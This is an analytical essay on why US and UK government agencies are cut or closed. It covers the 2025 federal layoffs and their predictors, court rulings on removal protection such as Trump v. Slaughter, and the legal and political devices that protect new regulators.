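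This is a problem for Carpenter and Lewis's theory, which depends on politicians reacting to failures, a part they did not test with American data. Targets are an imperfect measure, since a minister may care more about one public scandal than about a year of missed targets. But the British results suggest that some agencies end mainly because a new minister wants to make a mark.

Something similar may have happened to federal technology teams in the United States. After the cuts to 18F and the U.S. Digital Corps fellowship, the Trump administration started its own program, the U.S. Tech Force, in December 2025 to hire 1,000 engineers and other specialists. The government still needed technologists, and a new administration could claim credit for a new team.

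Party politics seems to matter less in Britain than in the United States. *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, which covers a broader range of public bodies, found that a body's legal form affected its risk of termination but a change of governing party did not. The two British findings are compatible because a minister can close an agency that a predecessor from the same party created.

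In October 2010 the UK's new coalition government listed many public bodies for abolition or merger, a plan the press called the "bonfire of the quangos". *Agency termination in the UK* (2015) found that advisory bodies were five times as likely as other types to be on the list. Age was also a factor, but political turnover was not significant. However, one round of cuts is weak evidence about age, because all the bodies of a given age started at the same time. If those from the late 1990s were listed more often, this could be because they were about 12 years old or because of the kinds of bodies ministers were creating then.

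### Who left the government in 2025

The mass dismissals of probationary employees received much attention but made up a small share of federal departures. Rogelberg (2026), in *The federal government shed 385,000 employees last year*, reports that 386,826 people left the federal workforce between January 2025 and January 2026. The vast majority resigned or retired, and about 17,000, or 4 percent, were laid off. The 25,406 probationary dismissals that Judge Alsup counted would be just under 7 percent of the total.

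The final number of probationary dismissals may be much lower than 25,406. A policy brief from American University puts it at 7,000, out of 24,000 involuntary departures, probably because agencies took thousands of people back. Some people are hard to count. Hsu (2025), in *Under Trump, 317,000 workers are out of the government*, describes Keri Murphy, who joined the Commerce Department in the summer of 2024 and had just received an award for outstanding performance. The department fired her, took her back under a court order and fired her again when a higher court overruled it.

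Many of the resignations were only partly voluntary. Hsu reports that many people left because they feared losing their jobs if they stayed. Others found their working conditions intolerable, including Liz Goggin, a social worker who quit after ten years at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Such pressure can drive out experienced staff even though the law protects them well against dismissal.

Total departures are therefore weak evidence of whether the newest employees fared worst. GAO's comparison at eleven large agencies is more useful, and it found only a modest gap between probationary employees and all staff. To measure the effect of the cuts properly, researchers would need to compare people with the same length of service in 2025 and in an ordinary year, and to separate dismissals from resignations.

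Growing agencies were also affected by a fall in hiring, which figures on departures don't show. About 122,000 people joined the government during the same period, 55 percent fewer than in 2024. A hiring freeze leaves an agency that is halfway through building its workforce short of staff even if nobody is dismissed, while an agency with a stable staff can manage for some time.

### What predicted which agencies lost staff

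In February 2025 the Stanford political scientist Adam Bonica compared the early DOGE layoffs with a 2014 survey in which more than 1,500 federal executives rated agencies as liberal, conservative or neither. Policy Analysis Lab's *Political ideology and DOGE layoffs* reproduced the analysis with his data on 118 agencies. The survey scores run from about −2 for the most liberal agencies to +2 for the most conservative. An agency one point more liberal than another was about 21 percentage points more likely to have had layoffs, after adjusting for staff and budget. Staff size made no clear difference, and agencies with larger budgets were slightly more likely to have layoffs.

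The survey's age is a strength, because Bonica's scores are over ten years older than the layoffs and can't have been influenced by them. Anyone who rated agencies after the layoffs would know which ones DOGE had targeted, and might call an agency liberal partly for that reason. Some accounts of the cuts, such as the American University brief, may have this problem. The brief says that agencies that seemed hostile to Trump's agenda lost a great deal of staff, while favored ones lost little. This may be true, but it would be circular if the brief inferred the hostility from the cuts.

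But opinions of an agency can change in a decade. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, sought more recent ratings from three AI language models released before the layoffs. He gave each model every pair from a list of 123 agencies and asked which one people saw as more liberal. The scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with the 2014 survey. They also predicted which agencies had layoffs by May 12, 2025, while staff and budget did not.

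Wu then had one of the models judge which agencies people would associate with producing or spreading knowledge. The National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health scored highest. Agencies with high scores were more likely to have had layoffs, even compared with agencies that seemed equally liberal. Wu tested this because some writers who have influenced the administration's allies want to dismantle universities, the media and the civil service as centers of progressive power. This result is less certain than the one about ideology, because there is no older survey to check the scores against. Wu also says that neither result proves what caused the layoffs.

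Both analyses record only whether an agency had forced layoffs, so an agency that dismissed a few dozen people counts the same as one that lost nearly everyone. Neither includes the share of staff on probation, which could affect the results if liberal agencies had been hiring faster under Biden. They also provide little evidence about young agencies, because neither tested the effect of age and both take their lists of agencies from the 2014 survey, which leaves out any founded since.

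### Separating youth from growth, law and politics

Data on individual agencies can help fill this gap. The table lists six that lost a large share of their staff after January 2025. The CFPB figure is the estimate for March 2026 given earlier, and the others come from American University, the newsletter Apricitas Economics, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *After slashing federal jobs, Trump administration ramps up hiring*. The figures in the table cover slightly different periods.

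| Agency | Began work | Staff lost |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Administration | 1953 | 31% |
| U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) | 1961 | 92% |
| National Endowment for the Humanities | 1965 | 73% |
| Institute of Education Sciences | 2002 | 87% |
| CFPB | 2011 | Nearly 30% |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 2018 | Nearly 40% |

The two youngest agencies lost a much smaller share of their staff than three of the older ones, so age was not much protection against an administration that wanted deep cuts. This comparison doesn't show that youth protects an agency, since these are some of the worst-hit agencies rather than a representative sample, and a court order kept the CFPB from laying people off.

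Fast growth explains some of the losses better than youth does, since an old agency that has recently hired many people can have the same weakness as a new one. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) dates from the Civil War but was still hiring in large numbers when Trump took office. FlowingData's *DOGE hiring and non-hiring data* (2026), which summarizes records that Bloomberg obtained, reports that the IRS hired 1,313 people in January 2025, then hired nobody and cut 11,000 workers, about 11 percent of its staff, over the next two months. The 7,300 probationary employees whom the IRS fired would account for roughly two-thirds of that cut.

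Growth makes staff easier to remove but doesn't give an administration a reason to remove them. Immigration and Customs Enforcement added about 6,000 workers in roughly a year while most of the government was shrinking. Many of them must have been on probation, but Trump wanted more deportations, so he had no reason to let them go. His administration had earlier kept the Justice Department's probationary lawyers for much the same reason.

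The lack of a statute helps explain why some offices closed completely, but not why others lost most of their staff. Each of the six agencies in the table is backed by an act of Congress. USAID's work is based on a 1961 law, and Brookings' *How will we know if DOGE is succeeding* describes how DOGE fired the agency's staff, shut off their computer access and took the sign off the building without asking Congress to change that law. Carpenter and Lewis found that statutes greatly reduced formal closures, which is consistent with these cuts because an administration that can't abolish an agency has more reason to remove its staff.

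Partisan dislike has the best support of the four explanations, but an agency's current reputation seems to be a better guide to it than the party that founded the agency. Lewis treated a president as unfriendly to an agency if it began under a president of a different party. By that measure, Trump counts as friendly to CISA, which Congress established during his first term, and to the EPA, which Nixon created. But CISA lost nearly 40 percent of its staff, and the EPA ranked among the five most liberal agencies in one of Wu's models.

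Youth is the hardest of the four factors to isolate. The ideal test case would be a young agency with a statute, slow growth and no partisan reputation, but none of these agencies fits. CISA comes closest, since it was six years old in January 2025 and had a statute. A former official warned about the loss of hundreds of experts there, but that doesn't establish why they left, and the overall figure doesn't separate new staff from longer-serving staff.

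Researchers could improve the test by adding each agency's founding date, legal basis, growth from 2021 to 2024 and share of staff on probation to Bonica's list. They would also have to include agencies founded since 2014. Wu's method could supply the missing ratings if the language models predate the layoffs. The outcome should be the percentage of staff lost, with dismissals, layoffs and resignations counted separately. If young agencies still lost a larger share of their staff than older ones with similar ratings, growth and legal protection, that would be good evidence that youth itself is a risk.

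Even then, the result would come from a single change of president. Lewis's data covered six changes of party in the White House, and he and Carpenter still found only moderately strong evidence of an early rise in the hazard.

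## Legal protection from political control, and the case against it

A founding statute seems to protect an agency against formal closure, but it did not keep USAID staffed in 2025. Legislators who want stronger protection can add insulation, meaning legal features that make an agency harder for elected officials to control, defund or close. For example, they can limit the president's power to fire the agency's leaders or give the agency its own income. Critics worry that insulation turns into entrenchment, protection strong enough to stop later majorities from changing a policy they were elected to change.

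### Why legislators tie their successors' hands

Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) gives the best-known explanation. A coalition that creates an agency has no lasting claim to it, because its opponents may win the next election and take over the agency with all its powers. The founders therefore settle as much as they can in advance by writing detailed rules and deadlines into the statute, giving decisions to a board whose members serve longer than a president, and requiring professional staff who are likely to resist improper orders.

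This also limits the founders themselves. A deadline that stops a hostile director from delaying a rule also stops a friendly one from waiting for better evidence. Opponents make the agency even less effective, because they often have enough votes to demand concessions and have no interest in an agency that works well. In one of Moe's examples, the workplace safety law of 1970, unions wanted the Department of Labor to run the whole system, while business groups wanted separate boards. Congress gave rules and inspections to the department, appeals to an independent commission, and research to an institute in the health department.

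Murray Horn, an economist at the New Zealand Treasury, described a similar tradeoff in *The Political Economy of Public Administration* (1995). Voters and interest groups give legislators more support for a benefit that will last, so legislators gain by making it hard to undo. Insulating an agency from political control makes it less likely that their successors will reverse the policy, but it also increases the risk that the agency will drift away from what the original legislators wanted.

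In *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation* (2002), Rui de Figueiredo concludes from a formal model that the groups that insulate agencies are those that expect to hold power rarely, not every group that is unsure of the next election.

A calculation much cruder than de Figueiredo's model shows why. Suppose a party expects to be in power for a share p of future years. Without insulation, its agency is fully effective in those years and does nothing in the others, so its average effectiveness is p. With insulation, the agency works every year, but only at a fraction e of its full effectiveness. The party gains from insulation when e is greater than p. If e is 0.6, a party that expects to govern 40 percent of the time gains by insulating the agency, while one that expects to govern 80 percent of the time loses.

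This assumes that a year without the agency means losing only that year's work, which isn't true for some policies. If inspectors have to make sure that nobody builds something dangerous, one year without inspections could undo the work of all the other years. Even a party that expects to win most elections would then have reason to insulate the agency from political control.

In a later book, *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), which covers the same period as his earlier study, Lewis tested whether insulation works. He looked at features such as location outside the cabinet departments, control by a board, fixed terms, and required qualifications for leaders. He found that insulated agencies lasted longer than others, and that Congress was more likely to insulate a new agency when a strong majority faced a president of the other party.

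That evidence supports insulation but probably overstates its effect. Congress may protect the agencies that already have the most support, and those would tend to last anyway. Like Lewis's earlier work, the book also counts hollowed-out agencies as survivors.

### How Congress protected agency leaders

For more than a century, Congress protected agencies from political control mainly by limiting the reasons for which a president could fire their leaders. This practice goes back at least to 1887, when Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission to regulate railroads. Congress usually combined these limits with a board, fixed terms and a rule on party balance.

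The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has all of these features. It has five members with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By law, the president could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". If everyone serves a full term, about three of the five seats come open in four years, so a new president would need most of a term to appoint a majority. It usually takes less time, because the president picks the chair and the old chair customarily resigns.

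A board stops one person from quickly reversing the agency's policy, and party balance gives the board at least two members who may object publicly. Fixed terms spread appointments over several presidencies. But all three depend on removal protection, because without it a president can dismiss dissenting members before their terms end.

### *Trump v. Slaughter* and *Trump v. Cook*

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the faults listed in the statute. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026.

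Chief Justice Roberts began his opinion with the constitutional text, which gives "the executive Power" to a single president. He argued that since no president can do all the work alone, the people who help must answer to the president, and that they do so only if the president can remove them. He also relied on a 1789 debate in the First Congress and on *Myers v. United States* (1926), in which the Court let a president fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent.

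The obstacle was *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the same protection for the same commission. The Court reasoned then that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, and therefore not really executive. Roberts rejected this. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies, judges cases against them, and sues in federal court. The majority considered all of these powers executive and overruled whatever remained of the 1935 decision.

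The most important statement for a new regulator is probably the general one that an agency exercises executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. An agency that licenses, inspects or fines companies would almost certainly fit that description.

On the same day, however, the Supreme Court ruled against Trump in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a case about the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors on its board, in August 2025 over an allegation of mortgage fraud. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". By five votes to four, the justices left in place a lower court's order keeping Cook in office, because Trump had not given her proper notice of the charges or a chance to answer them. They did not decide whether he could remove her after a fair procedure.

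The majority also held that the governors' protection is constitutional. It traced the Federal Reserve to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early Congresses had kept largely outside the president's control so that politicians could not manipulate the currency. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls this the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*, and suggests that courts may look for similar founding-era precedents for other agencies. A regulator of a new technology is unlikely to have such a precedent.

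Congress may not be able to protect a new regulator by placing it inside the Federal Reserve. In a footnote in *Cook*, the Court said it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Federal Reserve more regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy. In another footnote, the Court explained that a fixed term without removal protection only limits how long an official can serve, since the president can end the term at any moment.

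### What the Court left open

*Slaughter* did not settle the position of every official. Roberts left open the status of specialized courts outside the regular judiciary, such as the Tax Court. He also noted that some bodies only investigate and inform to support Congress's work, and may not exercise executive power.

The leaders of an office that measured compliance and published the results, while another agency enforced the law, might therefore still have legal protection. This is uncertain because Justice Sotomayor's dissent lists the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot fine anyone, among the agencies the ruling could affect. An office that reports to Congress would also depend on it for money, and Congress defunded one such office, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995.

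The Court also said nothing definite about lower-ranking officials. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), it had held that Congress may restrict the removal of "inferior officers", who are supervised by an agency's leaders, when a department head appoints them. That case remains the main constitutional support for civil service protection. In *Slaughter's Silence*, Bednar (2026) argues that the only defensible reading of the new ruling limits it to agency heads. But he notes that Roberts repeatedly referred to the president's "subordinates", a broader word, and left out the reassurance about the civil service that he had included in an earlier opinion.

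Sotomayor made the same complaint, and the government's lawyer had accepted at the hearing that his argument would also apply to inferior officers and perhaps career staff. Judge Furman rejected that broader claim in October 2026, which gives them some reassurance, but higher courts may disagree.

Bednar thinks the uncertainty will do damage even if the staff win, because people who expect to lose their protection may leave before anyone dismisses them. He cites surveys of federal employees in which job satisfaction fell from 64 percent in 2024 to 32.7 percent in 2025. In 2024, 72 percent believed they could report a violation of the law without reprisal, but in 2025 only 22.5 percent were confident they could. The surveys may have reached different people, and the drop came before *Slaughter*, so it shows the effect of the wider cuts. But the results give some idea of how little security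 a new recruit would now expect.

### Boards and votes without removal protection

Congress still controls how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several options. Congress can require the Senate to confirm more officials, make agencies follow set procedures before they act, or require a quorum or more than a bare majority of a board to approve a decision. On a board with three members from one party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would give the minority a veto.

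These rules are better at preventing action than causing it. A quorum rule can stop a president from running a commission through one loyal member. But as Bednar points out, a president who wants the commission to do nothing can fire enough members to break the quorum. Trump's firing of a Merit Systems Protection Board member in 2025 left the board without a quorum.

Whether this helps or harms a policy depends on what the law allows while the agency is inactive. If companies may do as they like until a regulator objects, a paralyzed board leaves them free. If the law forbids an activity until the board grants a license, paralysis keeps the prohibition in place, though somebody would still have to catch companies that broke it.

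*Slaughter* also makes it riskier to give a new agency broad powers. When a court strikes down removal protection, it normally leaves the agency's powers intact, so the president gains control of them. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, warned in a separate opinion that a company out of favor with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, then face a hostile rule from a second agency and a prosecution based on a third agency's rule. Legislators who create a powerful regulator now have to assume that every later president can direct it.

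### Money, duties and minimum staffing

An agency with its own income doesn't depend on a yearly vote, though the CFPB's experience shows that a hostile director can decline to ask for money. Fees are a common alternative but don't always provide independence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its costs from the companies it licenses, yet Congress still decides each year how much it may spend. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, can spend what it collects without yearly approval from Congress.

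Fees can also make a regulator too dependent on the companies that pay them. The Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the savings banks it supervised, and those banks could switch to a different regulator. Senate investigators found in 2011 that one of them, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12 to 15 percent of the office's revenue. The bank collapsed in 2008 after years of lenient supervision, and Congress abolished the office in the Dodd-Frank Act. A levy that companies can't avoid by changing regulators would reduce this problem, although a regulator with only a few large payers would still have reason to worry about losing one.

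Mandatory duties helped hold off the CFPB's layoffs, but they stop a director from abandoning work only if the statute lists that work. If the law requires an agency to inspect every licensed site twice a year, a court can count the inspections. A court would find it much harder to judge whether an agency has carried out a general duty to promote safety.

A staffing floor, which sets a minimum number of employees, is equally easy to check. Under a floor, an agency's leaders couldn't legally justify deep cuts by arguing, as the CFPB's did, that a much smaller staff could perform the same duties. But a floor doesn't ensure that an agency hires enough people, and an administration that wanted to miss the target could easily do so. For several years in the 2010s, Congress required the Border Patrol to keep at least 21,370 agents. The patrol had fallen below 20,000 by the end of fiscal year 2016,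 largely because it couldn't hire people as fast as they left.

A staffing floor can also waste money, since an agency has to keep the same number of people even if software or a lighter workload reduces the need for them. Because the floor covers only the number of staff and not their skills, a hostile director could replace experienced engineers with clerks and still comply. A floor for particular occupations, such as inspectors with technical training, would be harder to evade but would leave good managers less room to adapt.

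Lawmakers can encourage hiring by funding it, without setting a minimum staffing level. Government Executive (2026) reported bipartisan support for an extra $20 million to rebuild the staff of the cybersecurity agency CISA. AFGE, the federal employees' union, said other spending bills for the year provided enough money for current staffing levels. Funding makes layoffs harder to justify, but the executive branch still has to do the hiring.

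### The layoff ban of November 2025

The most direct protection for staff in recent years came from a spending law that Congress passed after the cuts had started. The law, which ended the 43-day government shutdown, took effect on November 12, 2025. Section 120, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later quoted in full, barred the use of federal funds to "initiate, carry out, implement, or otherwise notice" a reduction in force until January 30, 2026. Kullgren (2026) reports in *Trump Lawyers Drop Appeal in Legal Battle Over Shutdown Layoffs* that the law also reversed the layoffs agencies had begun during the shutdown.

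Such a ban works because every step of a layoff costs public money, such as the salary of the person who writes the notices. Officials who spend money that Congress has refused them violate the Antideficiency Act, and doing so knowingly and willfully is a crime.

Agencies told the court that they had withdrawn thousands of shutdown layoffs, but the administration went ahead with some older ones. Government Executive reported that the administration relied on advice from its budget office and the Justice Department that the ban didn't cover layoffs unrelated to the shutdown. The State Department planned to dismiss people on December 5 under notices it had sent earlier in the year.

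Judge Susan Illston first blocked the State Department's plan with a temporary restraining order. She found nothing in the text that limited the ban to layoffs begun during the shutdown. According to FedScoop, a Justice Department lawyer argued that the word "otherwise" made every verb in the list a form of giving notice, so an agency that had already sent its notices could finish the layoffs. Illston answered that the government had to follow the law, and that agencies could not carry out a layoff during the ban, whenever it had begun. Her reading seems clearly better, because the government's would make the words "carry out" and "implement" redundant.

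Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Shutdown Layoffs Paused Again by California Judge* reported that her preliminary injunction later in December reversed layoffs of at least 500 people at five agencies. The government appealed, and the appeals court suspended part of the order. On January 2, 2026, the court let the government drop the case. Kullgren notes that the government gave no reason.

The victory was limited because Illston decided on January 9 that the State Department did not have to withdraw its earlier layoff notices. She called the decision "a very close call", according to Bloomberg Government's *State Department Layoff Notices Can Remain in Effect, Judge Says* (2026). People who had kept their jobs through the winter could therefore still lose them when the ban ended.

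Lawmakers later extended the ban by two weeks. Shortly before it was due to end on February 13, Government Executive's *Congress paused all federal layoffs for 3 months* (2026) reported that the administration had issued no new layoffs while the ban was in force. That is a good result for one paragraph in a spending bill, particularly since the Democrats who had pressed for it controlled neither chamber. They had leverage because most spending bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

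But the ban covered only formal layoffs, so it did not stop agencies from dismissing people on probation, letting term appointments expire or making staff miserable enough to resign. Congress also has to renew such a ban in each new spending law, and the agency's supporters may have less leverage the next time.

### Which devices a new regulator can still use

The table shows the position for a new agency that regulates private companies.

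| Device | What it can stop | Position after June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal protection for agency heads | A new president replacing them at once | Closed |
| Board, party balance and fixed terms | One person making every decision | Available, but the president can fire members |
| Senate confirmation | A president freely choosing permanent leaders | Available |
| Quorum and supermajority votes | Action without wider agreement | Available, but cannot compel action |
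| Fees or other standing income | Defunding through a yearly spending bill | Available, but Congress can change it |
| Mandatory duties | A director dropping the listed work | Available |
| Staffing floor | Cuts below a set number | Available, but hard to enforce if recruitment fails |
| Ban on layoffs in a spending law | Formal layoffs while the ban lasts | Available, but temporary |
| Civil service protection | Dismissal of established staff without cause | Available, but under challenge in court |

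Congress has therefore lost its main way to keep a hostile person from becoming director. Most of the remaining tools limit what that person can do once in office.

### Should executive power answer to voters?

One argument against insulating regulators from political control is that in a democracy, the public should be able to take away their power. Voters can do so only indirectly, by replacing a president who controls the regulators. Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that people know whom to blame when things go wrong if the president has that control. He added that independent agencies are independent only of the president. They still need money and goodwill from Congress, so removal protection may just give more influence to the legislators on the relevant committees.

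Sotomayor accepted that responsiveness matters but said the Constitution also values continuity and impartial administration. A commissioner whom the president can fire at any time may hesitate to rule against the president's friends. She also pointed out that presidents had considerable influence even under the old rules, since they chose the chair and helped set the budget. The FTC's priorities changed from Bush to Obama, Trump and Biden. This weakens the claim that such agencies ignored elections, but it also suggests that removal protection gave them less continuity than its supporters hoped.

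Roberts's argument works best for decisions the public can see. Voters can connect a president with a tariff or a war, but they are much less likely to notice that an agency has stopped inspecting something, especially if nothing goes wrong before the next election. Presidential control gives them someone to blame without giving them the information they would need to assign that blame. Requiring agencies to publish inspection figures would help inform voters while leaving the president in control.

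Bednar also objects that presidents achieve their aims mainly through capable staff and less through tighter control. If so, a president who removes job protection may end up with an obedient agency that can't carry out instructions. This is a good argument for protecting staff, but a weaker one for protecting agency heads, who decide what the staff should do.

### Capture and obsolete agencies

Insulated agencies can also come to serve the industries they regulate, or outlast their purpose. William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 case, is an awkward example for defenders of neutral expertise. Gorsuch's opinion in *Slaughter* describes him as a former congressman who got his seat on the FTC largely through party loyalty. He also had close ties to Northwest lumber companies that had suffered bad publicity from an FTC investigation. Removal protection made it harder for Franklin Roosevelt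 to replace him.

The Interstate Commerce Commission had similar problems on a larger scale. Congress created it to restrain the railroads, but by the 1950s critics had concluded that it mostly protected railroads and trucking companies from competition. The commission lasted until the end of 1995.

Industries can also capture agencies that aren't insulated. An industry that can't win over five commissioners may find it easier to persuade one president, who needs donations and controls every agency. Anne Gorsuch had no removal protection as head of the EPA when she told business leaders that she would ignore their violations. Whether insulation makes capture more or less likely probably depends on who has more influence over the White House at the time.

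Protection from removal by the president did not stop Congress from closing the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress removed most of the commission's powers over several decades and then abolished it by statute, though one can fairly object that this took far too long.

### Binding people who never agreed

The most basic objection is that one generation has no right to govern the next. Thomas Jefferson argued in a 1789 letter to James Madison that every law should expire after about 19 years, by which time most adults alive when it passed would be dead. Madison replied that later generations also benefit from what earlier ones do, such as borrowing to fight for independence, and that if laws kept expiring, everyone's rights would be uncertain.

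Under American law, a legislature may pass laws that last indefinitely, but it may not forbid its successors to repeal them. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule attacked this rule in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002). They pointed out that legislatures bind their successors all the time, by borrowing money, signing contracts or starting wars, and that some of these acts are harder to undo than any statute. They saw no good reason to single out laws that openly restrict repeal. If they are right, a regulator would not be illegitimate merely because later Congresses could not easily abolish it.

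*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), by Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs, starts from a similar observation but gives critics of insulation more support. It distinguishes formal entrenchment, such as a rule that makes a law harder to repeal, from functional entrenchment, which achieves much the same through ordinary policies that strengthen a party's allies, weaken its opponents or change who makes decisions. Courts are suspicious of formal entrenchment and mostly ignore the functional kind. On this view, an agency may be entrenched even if Congress could repeal its statute tomorrow, because entrenchment also depends on how likely repeal is when a majority wants it.

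Defenders of insulation can answer that most of the devices in the table leave Congress free to repeal the law. When Congress abolishes an agency, elected representatives debate the question and vote on the record, but officials can empty an agency without any decision by Congress, while its law remains in force. A list of duties or a ban on layoffs prevents only this second route. It makes the executive follow the current law until Congress changes it, so it is hard to describe as rule by past legislators.

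This answer is weakened by the difficulty of repeal. Gorsuch argues that Congress can give away a power by a simple majority but may need two-thirds of both chambers to take it back, because presidents tend to veto bills that reduce their own power. The Senate's 60-vote rule makes most repeals harder still. A party could win the White House and both chambers on a clear promise to close an agency and still be unable to do it by law.

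That is a serious drawback, but the agency's founders usually had to clear the same obstacles, so it isn't obviously unfair to require the same of their opponents. A new majority also has easier options than repeal, such as cutting the agency's funding in a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Congress did this to the CFPB in 2025.

The objection is weak against mandatory duties and limits on layoffs, which restrain officials only while the law stands. It was stronger against removal protection, because commissioners chosen by the previous president kept wide discretion over matters that Congress had never settled. It would be strongest against a law that only a supermajority could repeal.

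### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. This is a compromise that gives the founders a protected period and then lets later legislators decide whether to continue. It also lets obsolete agencies expire without a vote to abolish them.

The independent counsel law shows how a sunset clause can end a legally protected office even after the courts have upheld it. After Watergate, Congress created special prosecutors in 1978 to investigate senior officials, and the attorney general could remove them only for good cause. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 1988, but Congress had to renew the law every five years. It let the law lapse in 1992, revived it in 1994 and let it expire for good in 1999. By then prosecutors had pursued both Republican and Democratic administrations at great length, and many people in both parties had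 concluded that the office had too little supervision.

But a sunset can also end a program that most legislators want to keep. In July 2023 CISA lost its authority to inspect high-risk chemical plants' defenses against terrorism because Congress did not renew the program in time. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator's objection blocked a quick vote in the Senate. If the law had been permanent, that senator would have needed majorities in both chambers to end the inspections.

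The expiry date therefore matters, because a four-year law passed in a president's first months would expire just after the next inauguration, when a hostile successor could veto its renewal. A longer term would let the agency build a record before anyone had to judge it, but the president might still not be friendly when the law expired. Alternatively, the law could guarantee a vote on the agency's future at set intervals and let the agency continue unless Congress passed a law to end it. That would give later majorities a chance to reconsider without the risk that one senator or a crowded calendar would end the agency by holding up its renewal.

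A sunset clause also makes recruitment harder, because an agency that may close in five years can't promise anyone a career. And it restrains only those who want to keep the agency, since a hostile president can stop hiring or dismiss people on probation before the expiry date. The protected period therefore gives little protection unless the law also says what work the agency must do during it.

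## Users and allies as protection

Legal protections restrain an administration that wants to cut an agency, while political support can make it less willing to try. An agency has this support when particular groups would lose something visible if it stopped work, and those groups can reach officials with the power to keep it going. General approval protects an agency less, because people who like it but never notice its work are unlikely to call their senator about it.

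### How a policy gains defenders

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several ambitious reforms after Congress had passed them. Kelman (2008), reviewing the book in *How to sustain reforms*, reports that most of the reforms later lost much of their force, often without being repealed.

Airline deregulation lasted. Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, protected established airlines from competition. Congress then ended that protection and scheduled the board for closure, which removed the old system's main advocate inside the government. Some of the airlines that had gained most from the old rules went bankrupt. New airlines entered the market, and companies invested in routes that made sense only under competition. The businesses that wanted the old rules back were now weaker or gone, and the new airlines had good reason to oppose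 a return to regulation. Passengers benefited too, but each had far less at stake than the new airlines.

In 1988 Congress added prescription drug coverage to Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, and charged the richest beneficiaries up to $800 more a year. Patashnik and Zelizer, in a 2013 article on why some new policies never gain support, write that opponents falsely claimed everyone would pay the maximum. Even poorer people, who stood to gain the most, turned against the law. Congress repealed it 16 months after passing it, according to the IBM Center for The Business of Government. The premiums had started before most of the benefits, so few people had received anything they would miss.

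Airline deregulation is an odd model for a new regulator, since it survived partly because Congress abolished an agency. A regulator usually can't replace the companies it oversees with friendlier ones, but it can give some of them a reason to want the rules to stay. For example, companies that have already paid to comply may not want cheaper competitors.

Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, explains how a few agencies a century ago got politicians to defer to them even when the politicians would have preferred something else. These agencies had a reputation, based on real ability, for doing something nobody else could do. They also had supporters so varied that no single party or industry controlled them.

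Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, campaigned for twenty years for a national law against impure food and drugs. Congress voted his bill down in the late 1890s and early 1900s. His bureau kept sending Congress its study results, and he and his colleagues lectured around the country until "Dr. Wiley" was a household name. More than 100 organizations eventually backed the bill, including groups of doctors, farmers and temperance campaigners, women's clubs, and a national business association. Members of Congress therefore heard the same request from groups with little else in common. They passed the law in 1906, and Wiley's allies then defeated attempts to restrict the department's work, part of which the Food and Drug Administration now does.

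Having many beneficiaries does not by itself protect an agency. The Interior Department paid Civil War pensions to people in every state, yet Carpenter calls it perhaps the most politically feeble agency of its time. Congressional Republicans and the main veterans' organization dictated how it ran the pensions. The department's irrigation service then squandered its money, and Congress put its projects under outside review.

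Carpenter's cases are good evidence that a reputation can protect an agency, but weak evidence about how quickly a new agency could earn one, because the three departments he compared had all existed for at least a generation before 1900.

### The people agencies took back in 2025

The cuts of 2025 provide a rough test, because agencies soon reversed many of them. Brookings counted 25,747 "occasions" on which the administration abruptly fired people and then took them back. A person fired and taken back twice could therefore be counted twice, and the count leaves out any reversal that no news report or press release mentioned. Some of the reports describe plans to rehire people, which agencies may not have carried out in full.

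Courts appear to have ordered about half of the rehirings, so those are weak evidence of political support. In about a quarter of the cases, or roughly 6,400 people if each case is one person, the agency announced the return without a court ruling or before one. Brookings interprets these reversals as a tacit admission that the cuts had endangered important work, but some agencies may have expected to lose in court.

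On February 13, 2025, the Department of Energy fired about 350 people at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The agency had about 1,800 federal employees overseeing more than 55,000 contractors. Arms control experts protested, and the department reversed the firings within 24 hours.

The Department of Agriculture notified 58 facilities that respond to avian flu about layoffs. Avian flu had raised egg prices, which Trump had complained about throughout his campaign. The department quickly backed down after several Republicans in Congress objected. The Indian Health Service also reversed its dismissal of 950 health workers after tribal leaders objected.

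Complaints achieved less at the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits. DOGE announced plans to close 47 of the agency's field offices, and members of Congress protested on behalf of their constituents. At the end of March, the agency's acting head denied that it would close them. The agency still lost about 7,000 employees in 2025, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and by April people were waiting an average of three hours for a call back. Members of Congress could defend an office in their own district more easily than thousands of jobs spread across the country.

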